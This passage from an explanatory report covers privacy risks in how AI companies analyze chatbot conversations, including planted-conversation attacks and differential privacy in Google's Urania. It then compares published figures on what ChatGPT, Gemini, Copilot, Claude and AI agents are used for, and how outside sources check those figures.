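The attack would be much harder against the real system. With 100,000 conversations instead of a thousand, the cautious attack on Claude models worked for only 2 percent of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. If Anthropic randomly draws 250,000 conversations out of 100 million, the target's conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being selected, and the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations to get 50 into the sample. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward," and notes that it publishes the dates of a sample only after the study.

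Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details of a study early, and that malicious groups already send chatbots huge numbers of messages. The risk to any one user still looks small. But if it is small, the difficulty of planting conversations protects users more than the filters do.

Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the results of its 2026 studies. In two weeks they couldn't identify any user, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording. Anthropic says it will raise the minimum group size substantially. The specialists worked from the published results and planted nothing, so their failure doesn't contradict the result of the earlier attack.

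Fixed labels leak less because they contain no free text that could name a disease. But readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by subtraction. If a company reports that 70 of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium, the last one must have been high. Annamalai and colleagues argue that an attacker could also push a small group past OpenAI's threshold of 100 users by adding fake accounts, though they haven't tried it.

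Releasing whole transcripts is riskier. WildChat removed personal details with software, but researchers still found sensitive conversations in the collection. Those conversations have since been deleted, but that didn't remove them from the copies people had already downloaded. Even if software removed every name from Rosa's transcript, a neighbor might still recognize a baker with lupus who is behind on her rent.

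### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a published result, whatever an attacker already knows. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A method *M* that involves some randomness is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

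Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

Including Rosa's conversation can make any result at most *e*^ε times as likely as it would have been without her, plus a tiny allowance δ. If ε is 0.04, that factor is about 1.04, so a reader of the results can learn almost nothing about whether she was in the data or what she typed. If ε is 5, the factor is about 148. If ε is 25, it is about 72 billion, and the formal guarantee offers almost no protection.

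A company can meet this standard for a simple count by adding random noise, typically about 1.4/ε. With ε at 0.1, the noise is about 14 conversations, which would make a count of 20 unreliable but would barely change a count of 100,000.

Descriptions in words are harder to protect, which is why Tamkin and colleagues said they didn't use differential privacy for Clio. Google's Urania addresses this by keeping conversations from the model that writes the descriptions. It places the centers of the groups with a noisy version of k-means, adds noise to the size of each group and skips the small ones. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each of several conversations in a group, from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes a description using only the most frequent keywords. Rosa's conversation might contribute "letter," "rent" and "housing,"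 but "lupus" could reach the description only if it were on the list.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of a million conversations and measured how many of the topics identified by a simplified copy of Clio it also found. Each total ε is the sum of the values from the separate steps, including 1 for group sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics also found |
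|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The keyword design alone loses 9 percent of the topics, and the noise removes far more. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues don't know which topics vanished, but rare ones are the most likely because small groups are the easiest to lose in noise. A language model rated the surviving descriptions above the unprotected ones in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons, though it gave both low scores.

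Even a weak privacy setting can hinder an attacker in practice. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with ε at 25, the share of correct answers fell from 100 percent to 48 percent with Claude models. The noise sometimes added an unrelated disease to the description, and the attacker couldn't tell which diseases were real.

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who blogs at *Ted is writing things*, thinks Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic analyzes only a sample and wasn't sharing the data publicly. But he argues that companies should at least explain why they think they can do without it. That explanation matters more now that Anthropic has published group descriptions from its 2026 studies.

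Google has since used Urania on its own chatbot, Gemini. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) sorted 2.1 million conversations about creating and editing images into five categories and about 800 smaller groups, without looking at any image or prompt. Their total ε was at most 0.04, far stricter than any setting in the original test. But the noise prevented precise comparisons of how users in different categories word their prompts.

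Sampling probably explains much of that low figure. If each conversation has a chance *q* of being in the sample, and the analysis of the sample has privacy level ε, the level for everybody's conversations is

ln(1 + *q*(*e*^ε − 1))

when δ is 0. With a 1 percent sample, an analysis with ε at 1.6 gives an overall level of about 0.04. A company with billions of conversations can therefore offer a strong guarantee and still publish detailed results.

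However, the guarantee covers a single conversation, not all of a person's conversations together. If Rosa had 50 conversations about lupus, the limits would add up to 50 × 0.04 = 2, and the factor would rise from 1.04 to about 7.4. Liu and colleagues consider protecting users across all their conversations an open problem for systems like Urania.

Protecting privacy is much easier when the categories are fixed. Suppose a company sorts a million conversations into 20 categories and adds noise to each total, with the privacy parameter ε set to 0.1. The typical error is 14 conversations, or 0.0014 percentage points. To protect all the conversations of a user who has up to 100 of them, the company would need 100 times as much noise, which would raise the typical error to only 0.14 points. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to withhold the broad usage distribution, though it does justify withholding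 small groups and detailed descriptions.

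## What chatbots and AI agents are mostly used for

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have all published analyses of how people use their AI products. Most use of general chatbots is everyday help with advice, writing and information. Programming is the most common use of Claude, which has far more programmers among its users. Advanced science and mathematics, the uses that companies like to advertise, make up well under 1 percent of messages on ChatGPT, and messages that suggest the user may be suicidal also make up well under 1 percent.

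### ChatGPT

OpenAI's regularly updated *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage themselves. It leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably understates business and technical use. According to an earlier OpenAI description of the series (2026), it also excludes users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of training on their data. Much of ChatGPT's homework help for younger pupils is therefore missing.

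OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information seeking were still the leading uses in the second quarter of 2026. Multimedia, such as making and analyzing images, grew fastest, reaching 7.8 percent of messages worldwide and more than 10 percent in Brazil and Colombia. Part of that growth probably came from the new image tool OpenAI released in April.

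People are more than twice as likely to give ChatGPT a task at work as outside work. This is the main figure behind that report's title, which suggests that people are moving from asking ChatGPT questions to having it do tasks. The figure compares two settings, so it doesn't show a change over time.

The baseline for all these figures is the 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes its sample as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance made up 28.3 percent of messages, writing 28.1 percent and information seeking 21.3 percent, for a total of nearly 80 percent. A small change in the definitions could reverse the order of guidance and writing. Programming accounted for only 4.2 percent.

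The study also sorted messages by what the user wanted. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users asked for information or advice in about 49 percent of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a draft, in 40 percent, and did neither in 11 percent. In work-related messages, they asked it to produce something 56 percent of the time.

Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 percent. The number of work messages still more than tripled, because total messages grew from about 450 million to 2.6 billion a day. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other use stayed in line with past trends in the first quarter of 2026.

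### Gemini and Copilot

Personal use makes up an even larger share of interactions in Google's data. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 14.65 million interactions from April 6 to 19, 2026, drawn from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine, and unpaid use of the Gemini API. In the app and AI Mode, over 86 percent of interactions were unrelated to work.

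Google nevertheless estimates that between 135 and 260 million people a month use these products for work. It gets this range by multiplying the number of users by 14 percent, the share of interactions that concern work. The true number could be much lower if a few people asked all the work questions, or as high as the total number of users if one in seven of each user's questions concerned work.

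The study's broadest claims are about coverage rather than amount of use. AI conversations touched on activities that fill 98 percent of Americans' waking hours, but an activity can count as covered even if hardly anybody asks about it. In a sample of 15 million, a group of similar questions from just ten users was large enough to stay in the data. Similarly, AI use spans occupations with 88 percent of US employment, but in the median occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21 percent of the tasks. In Axios' *Google* (2026), Google economist Scott Strand described AI use at work as both "very, very broad" and "very shallow."

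Google also compared what people ask about with how they spend their time. Search Engine Journal's *Google Data Compares Gemini & AI Mode Use Against Daily Life* reports that people ask about government paperwork, health, money and legal problems far more than the time they spend on them would suggest, and ask little about dressing or watching TV. Government services and civic obligations took up almost 20 times as large a share of conversations as of people's time.

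Part of that excess may be seasonal, because Google's two weeks included the US tax deadline. The June edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, found that tax conversations were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May (Anthropic, 2026). How much this matters depends on whether Google's software sorted tax questions under government or household finances.

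Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025) shows that what a chatbot is mostly used for can also depend on the device. It covers 37.5 million conversations with the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2025. Health was the most common topic on phones at every hour of the day, while work and technology led on computers during office hours. A single ranking of topics for Copilot would therefore depend on how many conversations came from each kind of device.

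An earlier Microsoft study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025), examined 200,000 conversations from 2024 and classified both what the user was trying to do and what Copilot did in response. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's activity is operating office equipment, while Copilot's is teaching somebody to operate it. In 40 percent of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common. A reader comparing two usage distributions therefore needs to know whether each one counts the user's activities or the AI's.

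### Why Claude's figures look different

Programming was the most common use of Claude in February 2026, at 35 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. That is about eight times the share that Chatterji and colleagues found on ChatGPT. The Claude figure comes from a sample of a million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat product, and Anthropic's API.

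Claude also has a larger share of work use. Anthropic reports that personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35 percent of conversations in November 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent. Together, these uses outside work made up 54 percent of conversations in both months, much less than the other companies' figures.

| Product | Period | Unit of count | Outside work |
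|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and AI Mode | April 2026 | Interactions | Over 86% |
| Claude.ai | February 2026 | Conversations | 54% |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | Conversations | 54% |
| ChatGPT, individual plans | June 2025 | Messages | 73% |

Much of the difference comes from who the users are. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data from about 9,700 people, roughly 30 percent worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Women made up only 12 percent of the sample, while over half of the ChatGPT users whose gender OpenAI can infer have typically feminine names. People who answer surveys may not be typical Claude users, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

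The figures also cover different products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, generates much of the API traffic in Anthropic's sample, while OpenAI's figures exclude its programming agent, Codex. Including Codex would raise OpenAI's programming share, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

The results also depend on how conversations are categorized. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted them by what Claude produced rather than by the task. In chat and Cowork, an agent for office work, explanations were the most common output, at 17 percent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth, though these shares exclude Claude Code.

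Claude's use looks much more like ChatGPT's when it is counted by output instead of by task. If a programmer asks why a program crashed and Claude answers in two paragraphs, the task is programming but the output is an explanation. The difference between the February and spring figures therefore doesn't show that programming on Claude fell by half.

No single task dominates use of Claude.ai, either. In the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of use, down from 24 percent three months earlier. The large "programming" category therefore consists of many small uses.

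The same output can also serve different purposes. More than 80 percent of the conversations that produced creative writing, guidance or recipes were personal, while about 80 percent of those that produced marketing content were for work. Plans and strategies were 49 percent personal and 44 percent for work. The personal ones were often travel itineraries or workout schedules.

Anthropic based each of its earlier reports on a single week of data, but it now samples continuously and can show how use changes from day to day. Personal use makes up about 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent on weekends. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peak around 5 a.m. An analyst who sampled only office hours would overstate how much people use Claude for work.

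### What people give agents to do

Agents make up a growing part of AI use, but most of the consumer figures leave them out. Google's study excludes the company's agentic coding product and paid use of its API, which many companies use to build Gemini into their own software. Anthropic has published the most detail about agents, so most of the evidence comes from its users.

People use different agents for very different things. According to Xponent21's *What Do People Use Claude Cowork For?*, Anthropic studied 1.2 million Cowork sessions in July 2026. Business processes and operations made up 33.4 percent, content creation and copywriting 16.4 percent, and software development only 8.7 percent. Claude Code, by contrast, is mainly used to build software. The usage figures in a report on agents in general would depend mostly on how many Cowork and Claude Code sessions it included.

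Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of the typical task, based on comparisons with freelance job postings, rose by about 25 percent over that period. The increase shows that people brought work that would have cost more to hire out, but it doesn't measure how well Claude did the work.

Counting uses is harder with agents than with chatbots. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, the agent may break the job into dozens of smaller requests to the model, which appear as separate tasks in Anthropic's API data. If a bug takes 30 requests and a question about a contract takes one, programming appears 30 times as often, even though each user asked for one thing.

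Counting tokens also gives more weight to long technical jobs. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, building an app typically takes more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while an explanation takes about a fifth as many. Building one app therefore counts as much as 15 or more explanations.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much people let Claude decide. A model rated each conversation from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). Translations and calculations scored low because the request largely determines the answer. Websites, games and presentations scored high because making them requires choosing among many possibilities.

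Users gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of it came from users leaving more decisions to Claude for the same kind of output, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. Claude Code users ran Anthropic's more powerful Opus models far more often, but this explains only part of the difference. Among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

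Anthropic's example of blog posts is easier to interpret than a third of a point on a scale that a model applies. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. That prompt may have included pages of instructions, so the user didn't necessarily leave everything to Claude. The scale measures how many choices Claude makes, not how much damage a bad choice could do, so an agent that designs a game freely would score higher than one that follows an exact instruction to delete a database.

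Google found much less delegation. In non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, people tried to automate a whole task in less than 10 percent of conversations. Most people wanted a partial draft, a review, ideas or information. Axios notes that Anthropic had reported more automation.

However, the companies define automation differently. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task with little further input, such as "translate this document." It also counts conversations in which the user mostly sends back corrections, such as asking for an email and then for a more casual version. Google would probably classify some of those emails as drafting help. Google's study also left out the coding agents that people delegate to most. The gap between the two companies' figures is therefore weak evidence that Gemini's users are more cautious.

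The most extreme published case of delegation is inside Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so some build tools to monitor the agents instead. An AI company isn't a typical workplace, but wherever agents produce more than people have time to read, people are giving those agents autonomy, whether or not they decided to.

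### Science, mathematics and medicine

Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announces free or discounted subscriptions for 10,000 researchers, meant to "radically accelerate scientific discovery." It points to Claude's work on protein design and to progress on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. These successes don't show what share of chatbot use is for science.

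The most useful figures for estimating that share come from OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026). In January 2026, ChatGPT received almost 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics, from about 1.3 million users. The closest available total is the 2.6 billion messages a day that people sent in June 2025, or about 18 billion a week. The share is then

8.4 million / 18 billion ≈ 0.05 percent

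or about one message in 2,000. The true share in January was probably a little lower, because total use had been growing quickly.

Other categories with similar names are much larger. Chatterji and colleagues found that 3 percent of ChatGPT messages were mathematical calculations. Even if all the advanced messages had been about mathematics, they would equal less than 2 percent of the number of calculation messages. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that science made up over 7 percent of Claude use in September 2025. But Anthropic's index matches each task to an occupation that typically performs it, so a student's chemistry question can count as science. The 7 percent therefore doesn't show that people use Claude to make discoveries.

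Chatterji and colleagues classified 5.7 percent of ChatGPT messages as health, fitness, beauty or self-care. Much of this category is people asking about their own bodies, which may be valuable but is very different from curing a disease. No company has published the share of chatbot conversations that contribute to new treatments.

Advanced science makes up a small share of use partly because there are few scientists. OpenAI notes that only about 0.1 percent of the world's population identifies as a scientist. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so the 1.3 million using it for advanced science would be about 0.16 percent of them. Some of those 1.3 million are students and engineers, but scientists don't appear to be neglecting ChatGPT.

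Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), published in November, covers 207,000 research sessions. The sessions came from personal plans in August and September, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Data analysis made up 33.7 percent of sessions in the chat product and 48.1 percent in Claude Code. Writing made up 32.0 percent of chat sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) adds that researchers spend an estimated 27.6 percent of their time on data analysis, so its share of Claude sessions is larger than its share of their working time.

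The other study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), examined over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages, counting each scientist equally no matter how many messages they sent. According to Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report also found that scientists and engineers used ChatGPT mostly for writing and communication, and least for analysis and calculation.

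Anthropic's and OpenAI's results conflict less than they seem to. Writing and data analysis are nearly tied in Claude's chat product, and Claude Code naturally attracts people with data to process. Anthropic also counts sessions, while OpenAI averages usage shares across individual scientists. In both studies, researchers mainly use AI for routine scientific work rather than for striking discoveries.

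That ordinary work may still speed up science, but perhaps not where researchers most need help. Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, who rated generating ideas and gathering data as the most important activities. They used Claude relatively little for either, and hardly at all for physical tasks. If a biologist analyzes data in a day instead of a week but still waits three months for cells to grow, the project finishes only slightly sooner.

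*AI in Science*, a Google study by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), found signs of such a bottleneck. Over 600 surveyed scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested ideas and a lot of time spent checking AI output. Survey answers are weaker evidence than trial results, because people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

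Chatbot logs also miss some of the most important scientific uses, because specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, aren't chatbots. The scientists in Google's survey used specialized models about as much as coding assistants. The work that Anthropic advertises used so much computing power that it could be a larger share of tokens than of conversations. The value of a proof or a drug also doesn't depend on what share of chatbot use went into finding it. The 0.05 percent figure is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT isn't mostly a research tool, but it doesn't refute the claim that its research uses justify it.

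### Emotional support and suicidal crisis

People often discuss chatbots as companions or therapists. These uses can be serious, but AI companies find that they are a small part of what people do with general-purpose products. In a 2025 analysis of Claude.ai, Anthropic found that people sought emotional support, personal advice or companionship in 2.9 percent of conversations. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages as relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4 percent as games and roleplay.

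These shares don't show how many people depend on a chatbot emotionally. The 1.9 percent could come from nearly everyone mentioning a quarrel now and then, or from a few lonely people who talk about little else, and the second possibility is more worrying. An app built for companionship would have a very different mix of uses.

For the most serious cases, OpenAI has published shares of users as well as messages. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is

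800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

or 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in another 0.15 percent, though the groups may overlap.

The share of messages is even smaller. About 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, roughly the same share as concerned advanced science and mathematics. The numbers of people are also close, at 1.2 million and 1.3 million a week. Someone who thinks ChatGPT's value to science matters despite its tiny share of use can't dismiss the suicidal users because their share is tiny, or vice versa.

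The 1.2 million is only a rough estimate. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce 800,000 false cases. It could also miss people who only hint at their plans or never mention them. We also can't multiply the weekly number by 52 to get a yearly total, since many of the same people probably appear in more than one week.

The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anybody suicidal. Many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor. Whether the conversations helped or harmed them depends on how ChatGPT replied and what they did next. But even if ChatGPT responded well to 99 percent of the 1.2 million people, it would respond poorly to 12,000 people in a possible suicidal crisis every week.

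## Checks on company figures from outside

Nearly all the figures on how people use chatbots come from the companies that sell them. Outsiders can't check these figures by reclassifying a random sample of the same chats, because they can't see the conversations. In 2025 the Washington Post wrote that there is "little way for those outside the company to know" how people use ChatGPT, according to beSpacific's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*.

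Outsiders can still compare a company's figures with other evidence, such as public collections of conversations, chats users have shared, and surveys. If the figures don't match this evidence, the company may be wrong, or the sources may cover different people or count different things.

### Public collections of conversations

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known collection. The researchers put two free chatbots, running on OpenAI's models, on Hugging Face, a website popular with programmers. Visitors didn't need an account but had to agree to have their chats published. From April 2023 to May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses.

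The researchers warn that many visitors probably worked in IT, that links on Reddit drew visitors from particular communities, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to hide what they were doing. Software flagged more than 10 percent of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. People who already paid for ChatGPT had little reason to visit, so the collection can't show how they use it.

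Even two analyses of the same collection can disagree. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of 1,000 conversations and put 61.9 percent of the English ones under "assisting or creative writing" and 6.7 percent under coding. The Washington Post classified 458 queries in 2024 and found 21 percent creative writing and role-play, 18 percent homework and 7 percent coding, according to Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* The coding figures match, but one writing figure is about three times the other. That gap is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the Post's 21 percent is about four points. Probably the Post counted essays as homework and business letters as work, while Zhao and colleagues counted both as writing.

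According to beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*, the Post also reported that researchers consider WildChat "largely representative" of chatbot use. That claim is hard to reconcile with the warnings from WildChat's creators.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, released another million conversations, from a website where visitors compare language models. They sorted a sample into 20 groups by topic. Five groups were about coding and software, three were about unsafe topics, and two contained so many near-identical prompts that someone may have used a script to submit them. They say the mix may not reflect real-world use. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) adds that visitors came to test the models and often began with hostile or explicit prompts. Almost half the conversations were with one version of Vicuna,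 the site's default model, and only 2,241 were with Anthropic's Claude 2, so the collection is nearly useless for checking Anthropic's figures.

A few heavy users can also distort a public collection. *WildVis* (2024) found a distinct group of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and another about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a later, larger release of WildChat and removed 3,099 IP addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. It also discarded everything from September 2024 onward, because the later data had huge spikes that didn't look like people chatting.

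### Shared and donated chats

For its 2025 analysis, the Washington Post used ChatGPT conversations that users had made public by creating a link. It downloaded 93,268 of them from the Internet Archive and kept the 47,000 that were recent and in English, according to aritang's *ChatGPT usage*. People classified 500 of these by topic, and AI classified 2,000 using methods OpenAI had published.

The Post, as quoted by Slashdot, concluded that people overwhelmingly used ChatGPT for "advice and companionship" rather than to get work done. Currier (2025) reports that in more than one in ten chats, people discussed abstract matters such as the nature of reality or their own ideas for medical breakthroughs.

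However, people create links to conversations they want to show somebody, and few would bother to share a request to shorten an email. Suppose 2 percent of all conversations are abstract discussions, and people are six times as likely to share one of those as any other conversation. Abstract discussions would then make up

(0.02 × 6) / (0.02 × 6 + 0.98) ≈ 11 percent

of the shared chats. The Post gave a margin of error of 4.36 points, but that shows only how well 500 chats represent the 47,000. It doesn't cover the difference between shared chats and private ones. Because the Post borrowed OpenAI's methods, the choice of chats is also a likelier reason for the disagreement with OpenAI than the way the Post sorted them.

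People who donated their whole ChatGPT history provide a better check on OpenAI's figures. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from 65,689 adults, or about one a week for each person. Health and medicine was the largest of 28 subjects, making up one conversation in ten, ahead of work and making images.

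Chatterji and colleagues, in OpenAI's study, put health, fitness, beauty and self-care together at only 5.7 percent of messages. The two results may still be compatible. Rutgers counted conversations in one country over a later period. It also sorted them by subject, while OpenAI's main categories mix subjects with kinds of help, so a letter to a doctor could be counted as "health" in one study and "writing" in the other.

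The Rutgers labels seem to reflect actual use, because questions about schoolwork rise in late August and fall by half over the winter break. But people who agree to give researchers a year of conversations may have less private conversations than people who refuse.

### Traffic through an intermediary

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from developers and other users to hundreds of models from different companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz produced the study, so it has commercial interests behind it too, but it can compare rival companies' models on one platform.

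The researchers never saw the text. OpenRouter ran a Google classifier on about 0.25 percent of prompts, from users who had agreed to this in return for a discount. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, which may be too little to identify the purpose of a long one.

Programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. For OpenAI's models alone, it reached 29 percent, and "technology" made up another 29 percent. By contrast, Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI's figure is wrong, because OpenRouter mainly attracts developers, and programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens of input, compared with an average of about 6,000 for all requests.

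Category labels can also mislead. Across all the models on OpenRouter, 80 percent of "science" was about machine learning and AI, with little physics or biology. Science made up more than half of the tokens sent through OpenAI's models early in 2025, but this is weaker evidence that people use AI for research than the label suggests.

### Surveys and forum posts

A survey can cover every chatbot a person uses, including conversations that a company has deleted or never analyzes, but it relies on people's memory. Brown (2026), in *How Are People Using AI Daily?*, argues that people asked about their AI use describe the impressive moments and forget the mundane ones. Brown's employer, the research company dscout, instead questioned about 2,000 people as they turned to ChatGPT or Gemini. The company has a commercial reason to favor this method, but Brown's criticism of ordinary surveys is sensible.

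Forum posts are even more selective, because people write them only about uses they find worth discussing. Marc Zao-Sanders, who runs a consulting and technology company, ranked about 100 uses of AI from such posts, mainly on Reddit, for *Harvard Business Review* in 2025 and put therapy and companionship first. Belshaw objects in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* that the ranking came without a methodology.

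Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, replies that anonymity lets people discuss things they would hide elsewhere, and that posts can reveal what happened after a conversation ended. These are advantages for learning what a use is like, but they don't help measure how common it is.

### How large is emotional use?

These sources seem to disagree wildly about companionship and emotional support.

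| Source | Population | Unit of count | Category | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zao-Sanders | Forum posters | Uses described in posts | Therapy and companionship | First place, about 4% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | OpenRouter users of open models | Tokens | Role-play | About 52% |
| Elon University | US adults who use the internet | People | Significant emotional or social use | 27% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT users on individual plans | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
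| Anthropic | Claude.ai users | Conversations | Emotional support, personal advice or companionship | 2.9% |

The forum ranking differs least from the companies' figures. Therapy and companionship came first with only about 4 percent of the data, because Zao-Sanders divided the rest among many other uses. Coding made up 8 percent in total, but he must have split it into several entries that each ranked lower. The list therefore doesn't show that people use AI mostly for therapy. Four percent is still double OpenAI's figure, which isn't surprising, since people post about what they feel strongly about.

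OpenRouter's 52 percent covers only open models, the ones anybody can download and run. These have fewer restrictions on content, which makes them attractive for role-play. They handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, so role-play on open models was roughly 17 percent of all its traffic. Open models also served about 58 percent of role-play at that time, which implies that role-play on all models was around

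17 / 0.58 ≈ 30 percent

of tokens. This is a rough estimate, because the shares come from slightly different periods and leave out prompts the classifier couldn't place.

Nearly 60 percent of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games and another 16 percent under resources for writers, so most role-play isn't obviously companionship. Without those two categories, role-play's share falls from 30 percent to about 7 percent, and much of that is adult content. However, the classifier has no category for companionship, so some conversations with an imaginary girlfriend may have been counted as games.

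Counting tokens also makes long conversations look far more common than they are. With most chatbots, the software sends the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. If every message and its reply add 200 tokens, the 50th request involves 10,000 tokens, and a conversation with 50 messages uses 255,000 in total. By comparison, 99 single questions that use 200 tokens each total 19,800, so the one long conversation would be 1% of the 100 conversations but about 93% of the tokens.

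| Unit of count | Companion chat | Single questions | Companion share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| User messages | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| Tokens | 255,000 | 19,800 | 93% |

The same activity could therefore be a tiny use or the main one, depending on the unit. Tokens are the right unit for measuring the cost of running the models, but none of the three units is right for estimating how many people might become dependent on a chatbot.

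The 27 percent comes from a survey of people. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) describes it as the share of online American adults with "significant emotional or social" use. The polling company YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults in May 2026 and selected 1,000 regular AI users, according to 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아*, a Korean news story. The story says the category covers asking chatbots personal, emotional or social questions, which could include how to decline a wedding invitation. Half of the people in this category said talking to AI made them feel better when they were stressed or angry. They make up about 13 percent of online adults, and their use is closer to what most of us would call emotional support.

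The figures also depend on which people are studied. The same story reports that 70 percent of 1,110 young job seekers surveyed in South Korea had at some point confided in AI.

We can test whether 27 percent of people is compatible with 1.9 percent of messages. About 49 percent of US adults use chatbots, according to the Pew survey in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). If 27 percent of adults use them emotionally, that is just over half of all chatbot users. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users send about 20 billion messages a week, by Zao-Sanders's figures, or 25 each. If 1.9 percent of all messages are emotional and 55 percent of users send them, each of those users sends an average of

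25 × 0.019 / 0.55 ≈ 0.9

a week, or about one every eight days. That is entirely plausible. The calculation mixes American and worldwide data, and the average could hide a small group that talks to ChatGPT all day, but it shows that the survey gives no reason to doubt OpenAI's percentage.

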